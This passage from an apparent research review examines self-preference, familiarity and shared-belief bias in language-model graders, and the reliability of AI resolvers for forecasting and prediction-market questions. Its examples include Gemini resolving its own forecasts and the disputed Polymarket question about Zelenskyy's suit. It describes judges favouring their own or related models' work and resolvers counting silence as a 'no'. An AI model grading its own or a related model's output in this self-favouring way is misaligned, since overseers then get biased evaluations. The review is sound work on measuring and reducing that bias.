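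Restyling code gave similar results. Mahbub and Feng had another model rewrite the judge's faulty programs in a different style without changing what the programs did. When Llama-3.3-70B compared its own faulty code with correct code from GPT-3.5, it chose the correct code 23% of the time before the rewrite and 55% after. Its ability to recognise its own code barely changed (13.6% before and 14.3% after). Judging from the percentages, this comparison seems to have included only about 22 problems, and the rewrite made no difference for some other pairs of models.

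They then tried a more thorough disguise. The judge paraphrased the other model's answer, so that both answers were now in the judge's own words. This should have removed most of the difference in style, and with it the self-preference. Instead, the judges voted for their own wrong answers more often, and also recognised them more often. With the style evened out, the main difference left was which option each answer supported, and the judges chose the option they agreed with. Mahbub and Feng call this "shared belief". (The paraphrase may also have weakened the correct answer's argument, which would add to the effect.)

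Another test checked whether judges favoured their own writing style over their own earlier answer. Each judge saw the wrong option it had originally chosen, paired with the other model's reasoning, and the right option, paired with reasoning the judge itself had written. The three stronger models moved towards the right option, so their own reasoning may have influenced them more than their earlier choice. The two weaker models moved towards the wrong option. Stronger models probably also write better explanations, so this isn't clean evidence that they favoured their own style.

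Rewording a text can't remove an opinion that its writer and grader share, because the opinion is part of what the grader has to judge. As with shared errors in general, the remedy is a different grader or new evidence.

### Answers, task claims and forecasts

The explanations predict different things for the three kinds of work. The predictions for forecasts are extrapolations, since these experiments covered only the grading of answers, code and other written work.

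| Cause | Answers | Task claims | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | More favour where the model's style is visible, especially side by side with another's | More favour when the patch stands in the model's own earlier reply | Almost none for a bare percentage, some if the resolver reads the predictor's reasoning |
| Familiarity | Favour for predictable text, whoever wrote it | Favour for code and reports that look the way the model expects | A lean towards news that fits the model's expectations |
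| Labels | Higher scores for "your own" work, lower scores for "another model's" | A small shift where the grader can point to a specific flaw | None if the resolver doesn't see the forecast, a possible lean if it sees "your forecast" |
| Shared opinion | The wrong answer passes even after rewording | Code passes if author and grader misread the requirement in the same way | The verdict can match a hidden forecast if both rest on the same false belief |

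The label prediction would be the easiest to test on forecasts. A resolver could judge the same question with the same evidence three times: once with no forecast, once with "you forecast 80%" and once with "another model forecast 80%". If both forecasts shifted the verdict equally, the cause would be the number. Any additional shift with "you" would be the label effect. Most questions should have conflicting reports or loose criteria, because a clear official record would probably produce the same verdict all three times.

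## Studies in which every model grades every model

Suppose several models answer the same questions, and each then grades all the answers. The scores form a table with one row per grader and one column per author, and the diagonal holds each model's grade for its own answers. Here is a made-up example with scores out of 100.

| Grader | Author A | Author B | Author C | Row mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
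| A | 80 | 70 | 60 | 70 |
| B | 66 | 68 | 52 | 62 |
| C | 70 | 66 | 62 | 66 |
| Column mean | 72 | 68 | 58 | 66 |

The row means show how lenient each grader is, and the column means show how good the graders as a group think each author is. Subtracting both from a cell leaves what neither explains:

residual = cell − row mean − column mean + grand mean.

The row mean and the column mean both contain the grand mean (66 here), so subtracting them removes it twice, and it has to be added back once. A's grade for itself has a residual of 80 − 70 − 72 + 66 = 4. For B it is 68 − 62 − 68 + 66 = 4, and for C it is 62 − 66 − 58 + 66 = 4. The other six residuals are all −2, so each model adds 4 − (−2) = 6 points to its own work.

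The diagonal residual is 4 rather than 6 because the extra points also raise the means. If n models all favour themselves equally, the residual is the true self-preference times (1 − 1/n), so the shortfall shrinks as more models are included.

A gave itself 80, which is 12 points more than the average of 68 it got from the other two graders. Half of that gap is self-preference, and the other half is A's leniency towards everyone. A also gave itself 15 points more than it gave the other authors on average, but 9 of those points reflect better work, judging by all three graders' scores. B favours itself as much as A does, but it is a strict grader, so the 68 it gave itself matches the average it got from A and C. C gave itself a lower grade than it gave either of the others.

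### Eleven models with a reference answer

Teja, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Composition, Not Conversation*, built a table of this kind while studying how well models answer questions about pictures. Eleven open models produced 158,400 conversations, and each model graded all of them, giving about 1.74 million verdicts. The graders had a reference answer, so they only had to decide whether the final answer matched it.

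All 11 diagonal residuals were positive. If each had been equally likely to be positive or negative, all 11 would be positive about once in 2,000 tries. The average was only 2.6 percentage points, or about 2.9 after allowing for the size of the table. The smallest residual was 0.5, for Ministral-3-8B, and the largest was 12.9, for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the weakest model in the study. Without that model, the average would be about 1.6.

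Leniency varied far more. The strictest grader passed 40.4% of the answers and the most lenient passed 72.0%, a range of about 32 points. The answering models' average scores ranged from 33.4% to 62.9%, so changing the grader could move a score as much as changing the model that wrote the answers. All 11 graders agreed on only 27.8% of conversations, even though they were given the reference answer.

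Most of the disagreement seems to come from graders that pass too many answers. The majority verdict matched human judgment on 96% of 400 checked conversations. Averaged over the study's 16 ways of presenting the questions, the majority passed about 48% of answers. Of every 100 answers, the most lenient grader therefore passed at least 24 that the majority failed.

If one lenient grader marks every model, all the scores go up but the ranking may stay the same. When each model grades itself, differences in leniency could put two equally good models 32 points apart, even without self-preference.

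### Leniency that looks like self-preference

Subtracting the means works properly only if a lenient grader adds the same number of points to every author's score. In practice, leniency mostly means passing wrong answers, so weak authors, who give more wrong answers, gain more from it.

Suppose a strong model gets 80% of its answers right and grades perfectly. A weak model gets 40% right, and when it grades, it passes every right answer and half of the wrong ones, whichever model wrote them.

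| Grader | Strong author | Weak author |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 80 | 40 |
| Weak | 90 | 70 |

The residuals are +5 where each model grades itself and −5 where it grades the other. This looks like 10 points of self-preference in each model, although neither treats its own answers differently.

The 12.9 points for Qwen2.5-VL-3B could partly be an artefact of this kind if it is also one of the more lenient graders. The effect could make all 11 residuals positive only if every weaker-than-average model were more lenient than average and every stronger one stricter. That exact pattern seems unlikely, but a rough version is plausible because models that answer badly also tend to grade badly. The 2.6-point average may therefore be somewhat too high.

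The experiments with known answers avoided this problem by counting wrong answers separately. In the example, the weak model passes half of its own wrong answers and half of the strong model's, so it shows no self-preference.

### Taking quality from human ratings

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used people to measure the quality of the work. Nine models answered questions and wrote summaries for 596 prompts. Three trained raters scored each text on qualities such as completeness, helpfulness and factual correctness, and the nine models scored the same texts with the same instructions. The researchers then fitted this equation, leaving out a small adjustment for the quality being rated:

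grader's score = a + b × human score + self-preference + family bias + random error.

The self-preference term applies only when the grader wrote the text, and the family term only when a different model from the same family wrote it. Each grader has its own a and b, so the equation allows for graders that are lenient or that barely distinguish good work from bad. For example, if people scored a text at 0.5, a grader with an a of zero, a b of 0.8 and a self-preference of 0.25 gives it 0.40 when an unrelated model wrote it and 0.65 when the grader wrote it.

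The equation also avoids the false alarm in the two-model example, where the weak grader gives every author 50 points plus half the true score. If the true scores were known, a and b would fully account for that scoring, and the estimated self-preference would be zero.

| Graders | Favour for own work | Favour for the rest of the family |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o | Yes | Yes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | Yes |
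| Claude v2, Claude 3 Sonnet | Almost none | Yes |
| Llama 3 8B | Marked itself down | No |
| Llama 3 70B, Mistral 7B, Mistral Large | Small | No |

The effects were around 0.02 on a scale where most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1, which is small in absolute terms but enough to swap two good models in a ranking. The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured themselves more on factual correctness than on most other qualities, which is a concern if they are used to check facts. Llama 3 8B marked itself down most on faithfulness, meaning whether a text sticks to its source, although the human raters saw little difference between the models on this quality.

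The estimates depend on the raters noticing what was good about each text. If GPT-4o's answers were better in ways the raters missed, any credit GPT-4o gave itself for this would count as self-preference. All three raters gave the same score 81% of the time, but nearly all the scores were high, so much of that agreement could be chance. When Spiliopoulou and colleagues replaced the human ratings with scores from an unrelated family of models, the pattern was similar. This makes careless rating a less likely explanation for the results, though it doesn't rule out that people and models share the same tastes.

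### The wide spread on Arena-Hard

*UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger numbers. Ten models answered 500 difficult chat prompts from the Arena-Hard benchmark and then judged the answers in pairs. The researchers converted each judge's verdicts into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players, and compared the rating each model gave itself with the average it got from the other nine. GLM-4-Flash rated itself 90% above that average, while GPT-4o rated itself 38% below it. On a second set of 100 prompts, the differences ranged from −21% to +56%.

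This is the same comparison as A's 80 against the 68 it got from B and C, and it doesn't account for how the grader scores everyone else. In the made-up table, it would give +12 for A, 0 for B and +6 for C, although all three favour themselves by 6 points.

Elo ratings remove general leniency, because one answer's win is always the other's loss, but they don't correct for poor judgment. As with the DBG scores, a model that picks almost at random will overrate itself if it is weak and underrate itself if it is strong, even without any favouritism. GLM-4-Flash may be an example, since on the second set of prompts its ratings had a correlation of only 0.19 with the ten judges' average ratings, against 0.94 for GPT-4o. Poor judgment is a less convincing explanation for GPT-4o's low rating of itself, but the other nine judges may have overrated it.

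The percentages are also hard to interpret. Only differences between Elo ratings are meaningful, and the starting value is arbitrary, so a rating that is "90% higher" on one scale could be 9% higher on another. The figures show that judges vary widely in how they rate themselves, with some favoring themselves and others marking themselves down, but they can't be compared with the 2.6 points from the picture study.

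### Graders that taught the author

A grader with a different name from the model it grades isn't necessarily independent of it, because the grader may have generated that model's training text.

*Preference Leakage* tested this with three teacher models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. Each answered the same 30,000 prompts, and the researchers trained separate copies of two smaller student models on each teacher's answers. The teachers then judged the students' chat replies in pairs.

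The leakage score is the percentage by which a student's win rate under its own teacher exceeds its average win rate under both teachers, averaged over the two students. Suppose each student wins 60% of the time when its own teacher judges and 40% when the other teacher does. Its average is 50%, so the score is (60 − 50)/50 = 20%. When the students are evenly matched like this, the score equals the gap in percentage points between the win rates that the two teachers give the same student.

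| Pair of teachers | Mistral 7B students | Qwen2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The score measures only how far two judges disagree, so the near-zero scores in the last row don't prove that GPT-4o and Llama are fair judges. If both give higher grades to the same style, they will agree about each other's students even when a person would disagree with both.

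The effect also appeared in a second generation, when the researchers trained a new model on answers written by a trained student. The original teacher wrote none of the new model's training text, but the score was still 19.3% or 22.3%, depending on the prompts. Diluting the teacher's text with other data lowered the score roughly in proportion, with no threshold below which the favour vanished. The score fell to 5.2% when the teacher only chose between pairs of answers for the student to learn from, instead of writing them.

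The teachers' accuracy at identifying their own students' replies was around or below chance. The replies did carry traces of their teacher, because a small classifier trained for the task picked the right teacher out of three 82.4% of the time. Rewriting the replies in a neutral style cut the score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. Familiarity fits these results better than recognition does.

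Human verdicts give some support to the idea that this favour is undeserved. In comparisons that people had already decided, GPT-4 wrongly chose a student's reply 17.8 percentage points more often than it wrongly rejected one. These results concern only chat replies, though, and the leakage was smallest on questions with a definite answer, such as maths. With forecasts, the greater risk is that a student learns its teacher's factual errors, which would make the teacher a poor choice to resolve the student's forecasts.

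### Shared character

Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, had models trained to have different characters grade the same stories. Shared character and model family matter because the model best placed to monitor another may be built on the same base model, and so may share its values and blind spots. A judge's character changed the scores it gave, but judges favoured stories from their own character or model family only slightly. Judges were no better at recognising an author's character when the author came from their own model family.

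This agrees with the picture study, where the choice of grader mattered much more than whether a model was grading its own output. It fits less well with the leakage scores of 20% or more. One likely reason is that the students had learned directly from text their teachers wrote, which is a closer tie than a shared family or similar character. The teachers also judged replies side by side, which tends to bring out more favouritism.

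### What the table can't show without ground truth

Residuals don't measure errors that all the graders make. If every cell of the first table were 20 points higher, every grader would be far too lenient, but the residuals would still be +4 and −2. The residuals also wouldn't change if all three graders shared a false belief with author A and each gave A 10 points too many. A's column mean would rise by 10, and A would look like a better author.

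A positive residual doesn't always mean the grader made a mistake, either. If A is the only model that can solve a hard problem, it will rightly pass its own solution while the others wrongly fail it. The table would then show self-preference in A even though A graded correctly.

Greater agreement among graders can go with lower accuracy, so comparing grading methods by agreement alone can favour the worse one. Zhang and colleagues trained a small network to adjust the ten judges' ratings towards their common average, and tested it on the 100 prompts for which they had human ratings. A version without information about what the judge itself would have answered cut the spread between judges by 66%, but lowered the average correlation with the human ratings from 0.65 to 0.51. A version with that information cut the spread by 63% and raised the correlation to 0.81.

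The method could be applied to forecasts, with resolvers as rows, predictors as columns and mean Brier scores in the cells. Lower Brier scores are better, so self-preference would appear as negative residuals on the diagonal. The method requires several resolvers, because in a table with one row every residual is zero, however biased the resolver is. Gemini 3 Pro did nearly all the resolving for Bosse and colleagues, so their table would in effect have one row. Even with several resolvers, the method wouldn't expose an error they all made, such as trusting the same mistaken news report.

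## AI resolvers on real events, and what ambiguous criteria do to them

An AI resolver can easily find the result of a football match, which leaves little to argue about, but other events are harder to resolve. For *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development*, Chainlink, which supplies outside data to blockchain programs, had GPT-4o resolve 1,660 questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events. The model's verdict matched the recorded outcome on 99.7% of sports questions, but only 85.0% of cryptocurrency questions and 84.3% of political ones. It had trouble with questions that had loose time limits or required a count, such as whether Elon Musk had tweeted about Dogecoin more than three times in March.

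The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) compares this test with one by UMA, the blockchain protocol that settles Polymarket's questions. UMA's own bot was right 75% of the time, partly because it answered many questions before their deadlines. The answers people proposed were right 98.2% of the time.

The resolver did not judge its own forecasts in either test. The study by Bosse and colleagues comes closer to self-grading, because Gemini 3 Pro forecast the questions and also resolved most of them.

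### Three copies and a tiebreaker

Bosse and colleagues started with 2,500 short texts, mostly news articles. AI agents turned these into 14,073 draft questions, and other agents removed those that looked trivial, ambiguous, hard to resolve or duplicated, leaving 1,499. The forecasts used research from late October 2025, and the resolvers worked between 15 and 22 January 2026.

Three Gemini 3 Pro agents resolved the questions, two with the same prompt and one with a different prompt. The two with the same prompt disagreed with each other on 70 questions, while the third disagreed with each of them on about 100, so changing the prompt altered more verdicts than rerunning the same one. On the 131 questions where the three agents disagreed, Claude Opus 4.5 agreed with the Gemini majority 74% of the time and overturned roughly 34 majority verdicts. The final count was 436 yes, 1,058 no and five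 annulled.

An expert forecaster then resolved a random sample of 100 of the questions, using AI tools but checking their output. This took an average of 13 minutes per question and up to 55 for the hardest. The expert disagreed with four of the automatic verdicts, judging that one yes should have been a no, one no should have been a yes, and two other questions should have been annulled.

From this, Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. Their method starts by treating every error rate as equally likely, so the estimate is (4 + 1)/(100 + 2) rather than 4%. The expert's tools may also make some of the same mistakes as Gemini, and the check would have missed those.

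### Whether the resolver saw the forecasts

Gemini 3 Pro probably resolved the questions without seeing anyone's forecasts. The researchers used a slightly modified version of the resolver prompt in the appendix, which includes the question, a description, the resolution criteria and "additional information". The paper doesn't define "additional information", but the agents that did the research before forecasting also received an item with that name, so it probably held background material.

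Hiding the forecasts doesn't remove beliefs that the resolver shares with the forecaster, but the way this study gathered information limits those too. Gemini 3 Pro came out near the end of 2025, so it made its forecasts from notes that GPT-5 had gathered in October and used for its own forecasts. A factual mistake in the notes would have misled both forecasters, and the Gemini resolver did its own searches in January. Gemini could still have favoured its own forecasts if it read the criteria the same way, or made the same assumptions about how governments and companies behave, when forecasting and when resolving.

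Gemini 3 Pro had the best Brier score, 0.134, but Google's older models got no obvious benefit from a resolver from the same model family. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.165 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.179, the two worst results of the five. This is weak evidence against a strong family bias, because they might have scored even worse with an unrelated resolver.

### What four errors can show

Four errors give a rough idea of the resolver's accuracy, but they can't show whether its mistakes favoured Gemini. Two were questions the resolver should have annulled, so neither yes nor no was correct. The other two were a wrong yes and a wrong no. Whether either helped Gemini depends on which side of 50% Gemini's forecast was on, which Bosse and colleagues don't report.

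Even with the forecasts, two errors would be weak evidence about whether the resolver was biased. Suppose Gemini's forecasts were on the wrong side for 20% of questions. A wrong verdict improves a score only when the forecast was wrong too, so a careless resolver's mistakes would help Gemini about 20% of the time. If both errors had helped Gemini, that would look suspicious, since two careless mistakes would both help it only 4% of the time. But if both had hurt Gemini, the resolver could still be biased. A resolver whose mistakes helped Gemini half the time would make two harmful errors in a row 25% of the time.

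The expert would need to find about 15 to 20 wrong verdicts to tell those two resolvers apart with reasonable confidence. At two wrong verdicts per 100 questions, that means checking 800 to 1,000 questions, which would take 170 to 220 hours.

The true rate of wrong yes-or-no verdicts is also uncertain, since two errors in 100 are consistent with a rate anywhere from about 0.6% to 7%. A rate of 3.75%, which is within that range, would explain Gemini's whole lead over GPT-5 if every error favored Gemini and the two forecasts were 20 points apart. The check didn't find a bias of that size, but it didn't rule one out either.

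The 34 or so verdicts that Opus overturned could provide more evidence with little extra work. Someone could count how often the rejected verdict would have given Gemini a better score than the one Opus chose. This count would miss mistakes that all three Gemini agents shared, because Opus never saw those questions.

### Questions that have no fair answer

All five annulments came from Opus, and the three Gemini agents would have annulled none. The expert found that three of the 100 checked questions needed annulling, but the system had caught only one of them. Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 3.9% of questions should be annulled, which would be 58 in the full set.

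In all three cases the data was unavailable. A US government shutdown had stopped collection of one set of figures, and for the other two questions, the sources that the criteria allowed didn't publish the required data. Metaculus, a forecasting website where people write the questions, has annulled about 8% of its questions. The rate for the AI-written questions is 3.9%, with an interval of 1.1% to 8.4%, so the difference could be chance. Outside forecasters who read 149 of the AI-written questions judged 12 of them, also about 8%, to be ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

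The prompt probably made the reluctance to annul worse, because it specified a verdict of "True" or "False" and mentioned annulment only in the instructions for the supporting argument and its weaknesses. Gemini also tended to accept Google's search snippets without checking whether the criteria allowed that source, despite the prompt's instruction not to stop at a snippet.

One question was whether the US Department of Transportation would list any new road-safety grants on its awards pages between 15 October and 31 December. Gemini checked the January version of the page, saw a "last updated" date inside the period and resolved the question. Opus recognised with one prompt that the current page couldn't settle the question, and with another it found copies of the page from the right months in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages.

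A question should be dropped if the figures needed to resolve it don't exist. If the resolver records a no instead, a forecast of 20% gets a Brier score of 0.04 and a forecast of 80% gets 0.64. Lower scores are better, so the 20% forecast is rewarded even though nobody knows which was closer to the truth.

### Counting silence as a "no"

Gemini also treated a lack of search results as evidence that an event hadn't happened. This is reasonable for events that would be widely reported, such as Bosse and colleagues' example of a US attack on Greenland. It is unreliable for obscure official actions, and their clearest case involves a sanctions list.

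The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps a list of people and organisations that Americans may not do business with. The question was whether OFAC would add at least five Venezuela-related names to it between 15 October and 31 December, under either of two executive orders. To answer, a resolver has to find every addition in that period, check which order each one falls under, decide which are related to Venezuela and count them. OFAC might announce three names in one notice and two in another, and newspapers might never report that the total had reached five.

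The Gemini agents got this question wrong. They found no search results suggesting that the event had happened, but that didn't show it hadn't. Most AI agents at the time had trouble with search forms, pages that load more data after a click, and long PDFs, so the list itself was harder for them to use than news about it. Newer agents may be better at this.

A resolver with this habit rewards forecasters that share it. Suppose OFAC did add five names, and one forecaster had given this a 10% chance and another 60%.

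| Verdict | Brier score of the 10% forecast | Brier score of the 60% forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Yes (correct) | 0.81 | 0.16 |
| No (false) | 0.01 | 0.36 |

The false verdict reverses the forecasters' ranking. The first forecaster may have given 10% because it had no news of planned sanctions, and the resolver answered no because it found no news of actual ones. This can happen even when the resolver is a different model and has no access to the forecast.

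The prompts in this study encouraged the habit in forecasters, telling them to give extra weight to the status quo and to grow more sceptical of an expected event when most of the time had passed without news. That is good advice for a forecaster, because most announced plans run late, but a resolver that reasons the same way is estimating whether the event happened instead of checking.

The forecasters in this study, though, did not lean towards no. Their average forecasts were between 37% and 42%, while the resolver recorded a yes for only 29% of questions. Even if 7% of all verdicts were false noes, the true share of yeses would be about 36%. The false noes therefore probably didn't make the forecasters look better as a group, although they would still have helped whichever model gave the lowest probabilities to events that the resolver missed.

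A resolver that treats a lack of coverage as a no could distort what people learn from the questions. Bosse and colleagues noticed that when a large institution announced a plan, questions about whether it would carry out the plan within three months almost always resolved to no. This is plausible, since the EU and national governments are slow. But institutions can complete many of these plans without much press coverage, so such a resolver would produce the same pattern. The expert found one false no and one false yes, too few to show how much of the pattern is real.

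### What counts as a suit

A resolver can find the right evidence and still have to choose between two reasonable verdicts. In 2025 Polymarket asked whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit between 22 May and 30 June. He had mostly worn military-style clothes since the Russian invasion. The rules, reproduced in Struct's *Will Zelenskyy wear a suit before July*, required an authentic photograph or video and named "a consensus of credible reporting" as the source, but did not define a suit.

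In June Zelenskyy went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, a shirt and trousers. Everyone could see what he was wearing, so the dispute was only about whether to call it a suit. A menswear expert told Wired that the outfit met the technical definition, but that most people would not think of it as a suit. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes a second conflict, between the stated source and precedent. When Zelenskyy wore a similar jacket earlier in the year, most news organisations didn't call it a suit, and Polymarket's process ruled that it wasn't one. By the summer, articles had begun to use the word. A resolver could answer yes by following the reporting or no by following the earlier ruling.

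UMA settles such cases by vote. Someone proposes an outcome and puts down a deposit. If anyone challenges the outcome, holders of UMA's digital tokens can vote, and those with more tokens get more votes. Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response* gives the results of three votes on the suit. "Yes" received between 5% and 8% each time, and the question resolved to "No" on 8 July.

The public argument was fierce despite a result above 90%. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* reports $242 million in trading and complaints that large token holders had rigged the result. The ten largest voters held about 30% of the tokens in a typical vote. UMA's co-founder denied any manipulation, and The Defiant found no proof of it. The chatbot Grok also took the losing side, answering that Zelenskyy had worn a suit in June, according to Boorghani's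 *Polymarket Embroiled in $160M Controversy Over Whether Zelensky Wore a Suit*.

### Measuring a resolver against a disputed vote

*Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) tested models on 259 Polymarket questions that traders had challenged and UMA had since settled. Each model searched the web and resolved every question three times, and its majority answer counted as its verdict.

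| Model | Matched UMA's final outcome | Same answer all three times |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.58% | 87.64% |
| Qwen Max | 89.19% | 96.14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.03% | 95.75% |
| GPT-4o | 78.38% | 64.09% |
| GPT-4o Search Preview | 71.43% | 86.10% |

The match of almost 90% on these hard questions may be inflated, because UMA had already settled them when the models searched for evidence. Wen and colleagues told the models to use only information from before the decision, but they describe no other safeguard, and a search could easily have turned up an article about the result.

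The paper also doesn't report what share of these questions resolved no, which we need as a baseline for the percentages. If three-quarters had, a program that always answered no would have matched 75% of the resolutions and beaten the worst model. Without that share, we can't tell how much of the agreement reflects good judgement and how much the tendency to answer no.

A mismatch doesn't prove that the model was wrong, either. UMA takes tokens from voters on the losing side and gives them to the winners, so a voter does best by predicting what the others will choose. That is usually the true answer, but not always. Astral Codex Ten describes a vote in March 2025 on whether Ukraine had agreed to a minerals deal with the United States. No full agreement existed. Traders who had bet on yes pushed for a vote when few people were paying attention, and Polymarket's staff stepped in two minutes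 before the end, too late to change the result. The final vote was 99% for yes, so a model that correctly said no would be graded as wrong.

Wen and colleagues also tested whether models could predict which questions traders would challenge. They gave the models only the rules and dates for 549 challenged questions and 549 unchallenged ones, so random guessing would be right half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best at 57%, and GPT-4o scored 40%. The researchers conclude that disputes arise mainly from changing facts and conflicting reports, and that the quality of the wording isn't decisive.

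The test does not fully support that conclusion, because the models may have been bad at spotting weak wording. *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) applied a statistical model to 529,408 Polymarket questions, of which traders had challenged 1,634, or 0.31%. Using information available when a question opened, the statistical model rated a challenged question as more likely to be challenged than an unchallenged one 78% of the time.

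Predicted risk still doesn't identify individual disputes. Of the 5% of questions with the highest predicted risk, only about 1.7% were challenged, and they accounted for 27% of all challenges. The ranking is good enough to choose which questions a person should reread before those questions open, but a platform that rejected the whole group would throw out about 58 questions that would not have been disputed for each dispute it avoided.

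### Does ambiguity leave more room for self-preference?

No study has tested whether models favour their own forecasts more when the criteria are vague. But this could plausibly happen even if the model makes no factual mistake and never sees the forecast while grading.

Suppose one model takes "suit" in the technical sense and gives Zelenskyy an 80% chance of wearing one, because he already owns a jacket that would qualify. A second model takes it to mean a business suit with a tie and gives 5%. If the first model resolves the question in a fresh context, it will probably read the word the same way and record a yes. Its Brier score is then 0.04 and the second model's is 0.90, where lower is better. If the second model resolves it, the answer is no and the scores are 0.64 for the first model and almost zero for the second, so each model gets the better score when it resolves the question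 itself.

An expert checking either verdict might well accept it as a fair reading of the rules, so an error rate such as the 4.9% for Gemini would not include this kind of favouritism.

The argument depends on a model reading a vague question the same way on different occasions, and results from Wen and colleagues suggest that some models do. Qwen Max gave the same answer all three times on 249 of the 259 disputed questions, but matched UMA's outcome on only 231. So on at least 18 questions, it contradicted UMA's outcome all three times. Some of this consistency may come from finding the same articles in each search, and a model forecasting months earlier could not have read those articles.

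Evidence from other kinds of grading is mixed on whether vague criteria increase bias. Unblinded assessors in clinical trials were biased mainly when judging subjective outcomes, but in tests by Pombal and colleagues, GPT-5 favoured its own work far more on code than on medical replies. A vague criterion may give a grader more freedom without leading it to favour itself.

Researchers could test the effect of ambiguity directly by writing a loose and a tight version of each question. Several models would forecast both versions and later resolve them without seeing any forecasts. If ambiguity matters, each model's advantage from resolving the questions itself should be larger on the loose versions.

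### Rewriting the question

Question writers can remove much of this freedom before anyone makes a forecast. Mahrous and Di Pietro found large differences between questions depending on where the answer was supposed to come from.

| Source of the answer | Share that traders challenged |
|---|---|
| Automatic price feed on a blockchain | 0.08% |
| Official sports result | 0.15% |
| Financial data feed | 0.26% |
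| Only what the description says | 0.66% |
| No identifiable source | 1.01% |

Some of this comes from subject matter, since prices are easier to settle than politics. After adjusting for topic and date, the odds of a challenge were still about five times higher for questions with no identifiable source than for those with an automatic feed. Among questions of the same kind, each extra school grade of reading difficulty was associated with 23% higher odds of a challenge. These associations may not be causal, since a writer may use harder language because the subject is harder.

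The suit question shows what better criteria look like. The right-hand column below is one possible rewrite.

| Part | Original question | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Zelenskyy wears "a suit" | He wears a matching jacket and trousers, a collared shirt and a necktie |
| Known borderline case | Not mentioned | The jacket from the Pope's funeral in April does not count |
| Period | 22 May to 30 June 2025, US Eastern Time | 00:00 UTC on 22 May to 23:59 UTC on 30 June 2025 |
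| Source | A consensus of credible reporting | A photograph or video that AP, Reuters or AFP publishes by 23:59 UTC on 3 July, whatever the caption calls the outfit |
| Fallback | Otherwise no | No, if none of the three publishes a qualifying image by then |
| Annulment | No rule | Annul if their images leave it unclear whether he wore every item, or if all three archives are unavailable |

Under these rules, the resolver only has to look for the listed items. The NATO outfit had no tie, so the answer is no, regardless of the earlier ruling or the wording of news articles.

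Polymarket made several of the same changes itself. Orrery's *Zelenskyy wears a suit and tie during next Trump meeting?* is a copy of a question that ran from November 2025 to March 2026. Its rules list a jacket, trousers, dress shirt and necktie, link to a picture of an earlier outfit that would not qualify, give a deadline with a time zone, and resolve the question to no if the presidents don't meet. But the clothes must still be a suit "as commonly understood", the source is still a consensus of credible reporting, and there is no annulment rule.

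In their prompts, Bosse and colleagues also told their question-writing agents that a question should have a start date as well as a deadline, so that earlier events don't count by accident. Its source has to exist, and contain the answer, by the time of resolution. If a word is too hard to define, the agent can substitute something measurable. For example, instead of asking whether China and Taiwan will go to war, it could ask whether either will fire more than ten missiles at the other within 24 hours. The resolver also has to be told the annulment rule and allowed to answer "annul" as well as yes or no.

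Criteria that name a source can still be ambiguous. Astral Codex Ten describes a question about how many people watched the 2025 Oscars, which the betting site Kalshi was to settle when a major news outlet published the figure. The New York Times published one number within minutes and a higher one the next day, and Kalshi used the first. A rule about revisions would have settled which number counted.

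Another question relied on a map by the Institute for the Study of War to decide whether Russia had captured a Ukrainian town. A few hours before the deadline, an unauthorised edit showed the town as captured, and Polymarket resolved the question to yes although Russia had not captured it. Requiring the map to still show the capture two days later would probably have prevented this.

Adding more rules has limits too. Mahrous and Di Pietro found that questions with any clause about special cases, such as a postponement or a tie, had 3.8 times the odds of a challenge compared with questions without one. Among questions with such clauses, those covering more cases had lower odds. Writers probably add these clauses when they expect trouble, and thorough ones probably help. But long rules are also harder to read, and questions with harder-to-read rules had more disputes.

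A more precise question can also miss what people wanted to know. If Zelenskyy had worn a matching black suit with an open collar, nearly everyone would have said he was wearing a suit, but the rewritten question would still have resolved to no.

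## Forecasting studies in which AI grades AI forecasts

Applying the control used by Roytburg and colleagues to forecasts would mean having two unrelated models, A and B, forecast and later resolve the same yes-or-no questions while people established the outcomes. A fuller test would also measure how seeing a forecast affects a model's verdict. Each model would resolve every question three times, once with no forecast, once with A's forecast and once with B's. The people would see neither the forecasts nor the models' verdicts.

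No published study appears to have run this test. In the study by Bosse and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro both forecast and resolved questions, but no unrelated model resolved the full set, and a person checked only 100 verdicts. Other forecasting studies include one or two parts of this test's design.

### What the full test would measure

Suppose A forecast 1,000 questions and, according to the human record, was on the wrong side of 50% on 200 of them. A wrong verdict can improve A's score only on those 200. The table shows, with made-up numbers, how many of the 200 each resolver gets wrong.

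| Resolver | No forecast shown | A's forecast shown |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 20 |
| B | 6 | 10 |

When no forecast is shown, A makes six more errors in its own favour than B does. A may be repeating the factual errors behind its forecasts, or it may be more error-prone in general when resolving questions. Comparing A and B on the questions that B forecast wrongly would help to distinguish these explanations. If A also makes twice as many errors as B on those questions, the second explanation is more likely.

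When the graders are shown A's forecasts, B makes four more errors and A makes eight more. B's extra errors can't be self-preference, because the forecasts aren't its own. A's increase is four errors larger than B's, which might be because A favours its own forecasts or because it is more easily swayed by any number it is shown. Showing B's forecasts to A would show which explanation is right.

A gap of 12 to 6 could easily be due to chance. Reliably detecting a difference of that proportion would take about 4,000 questions, and at 13 minutes a question, people would need almost 900 hours to resolve them.

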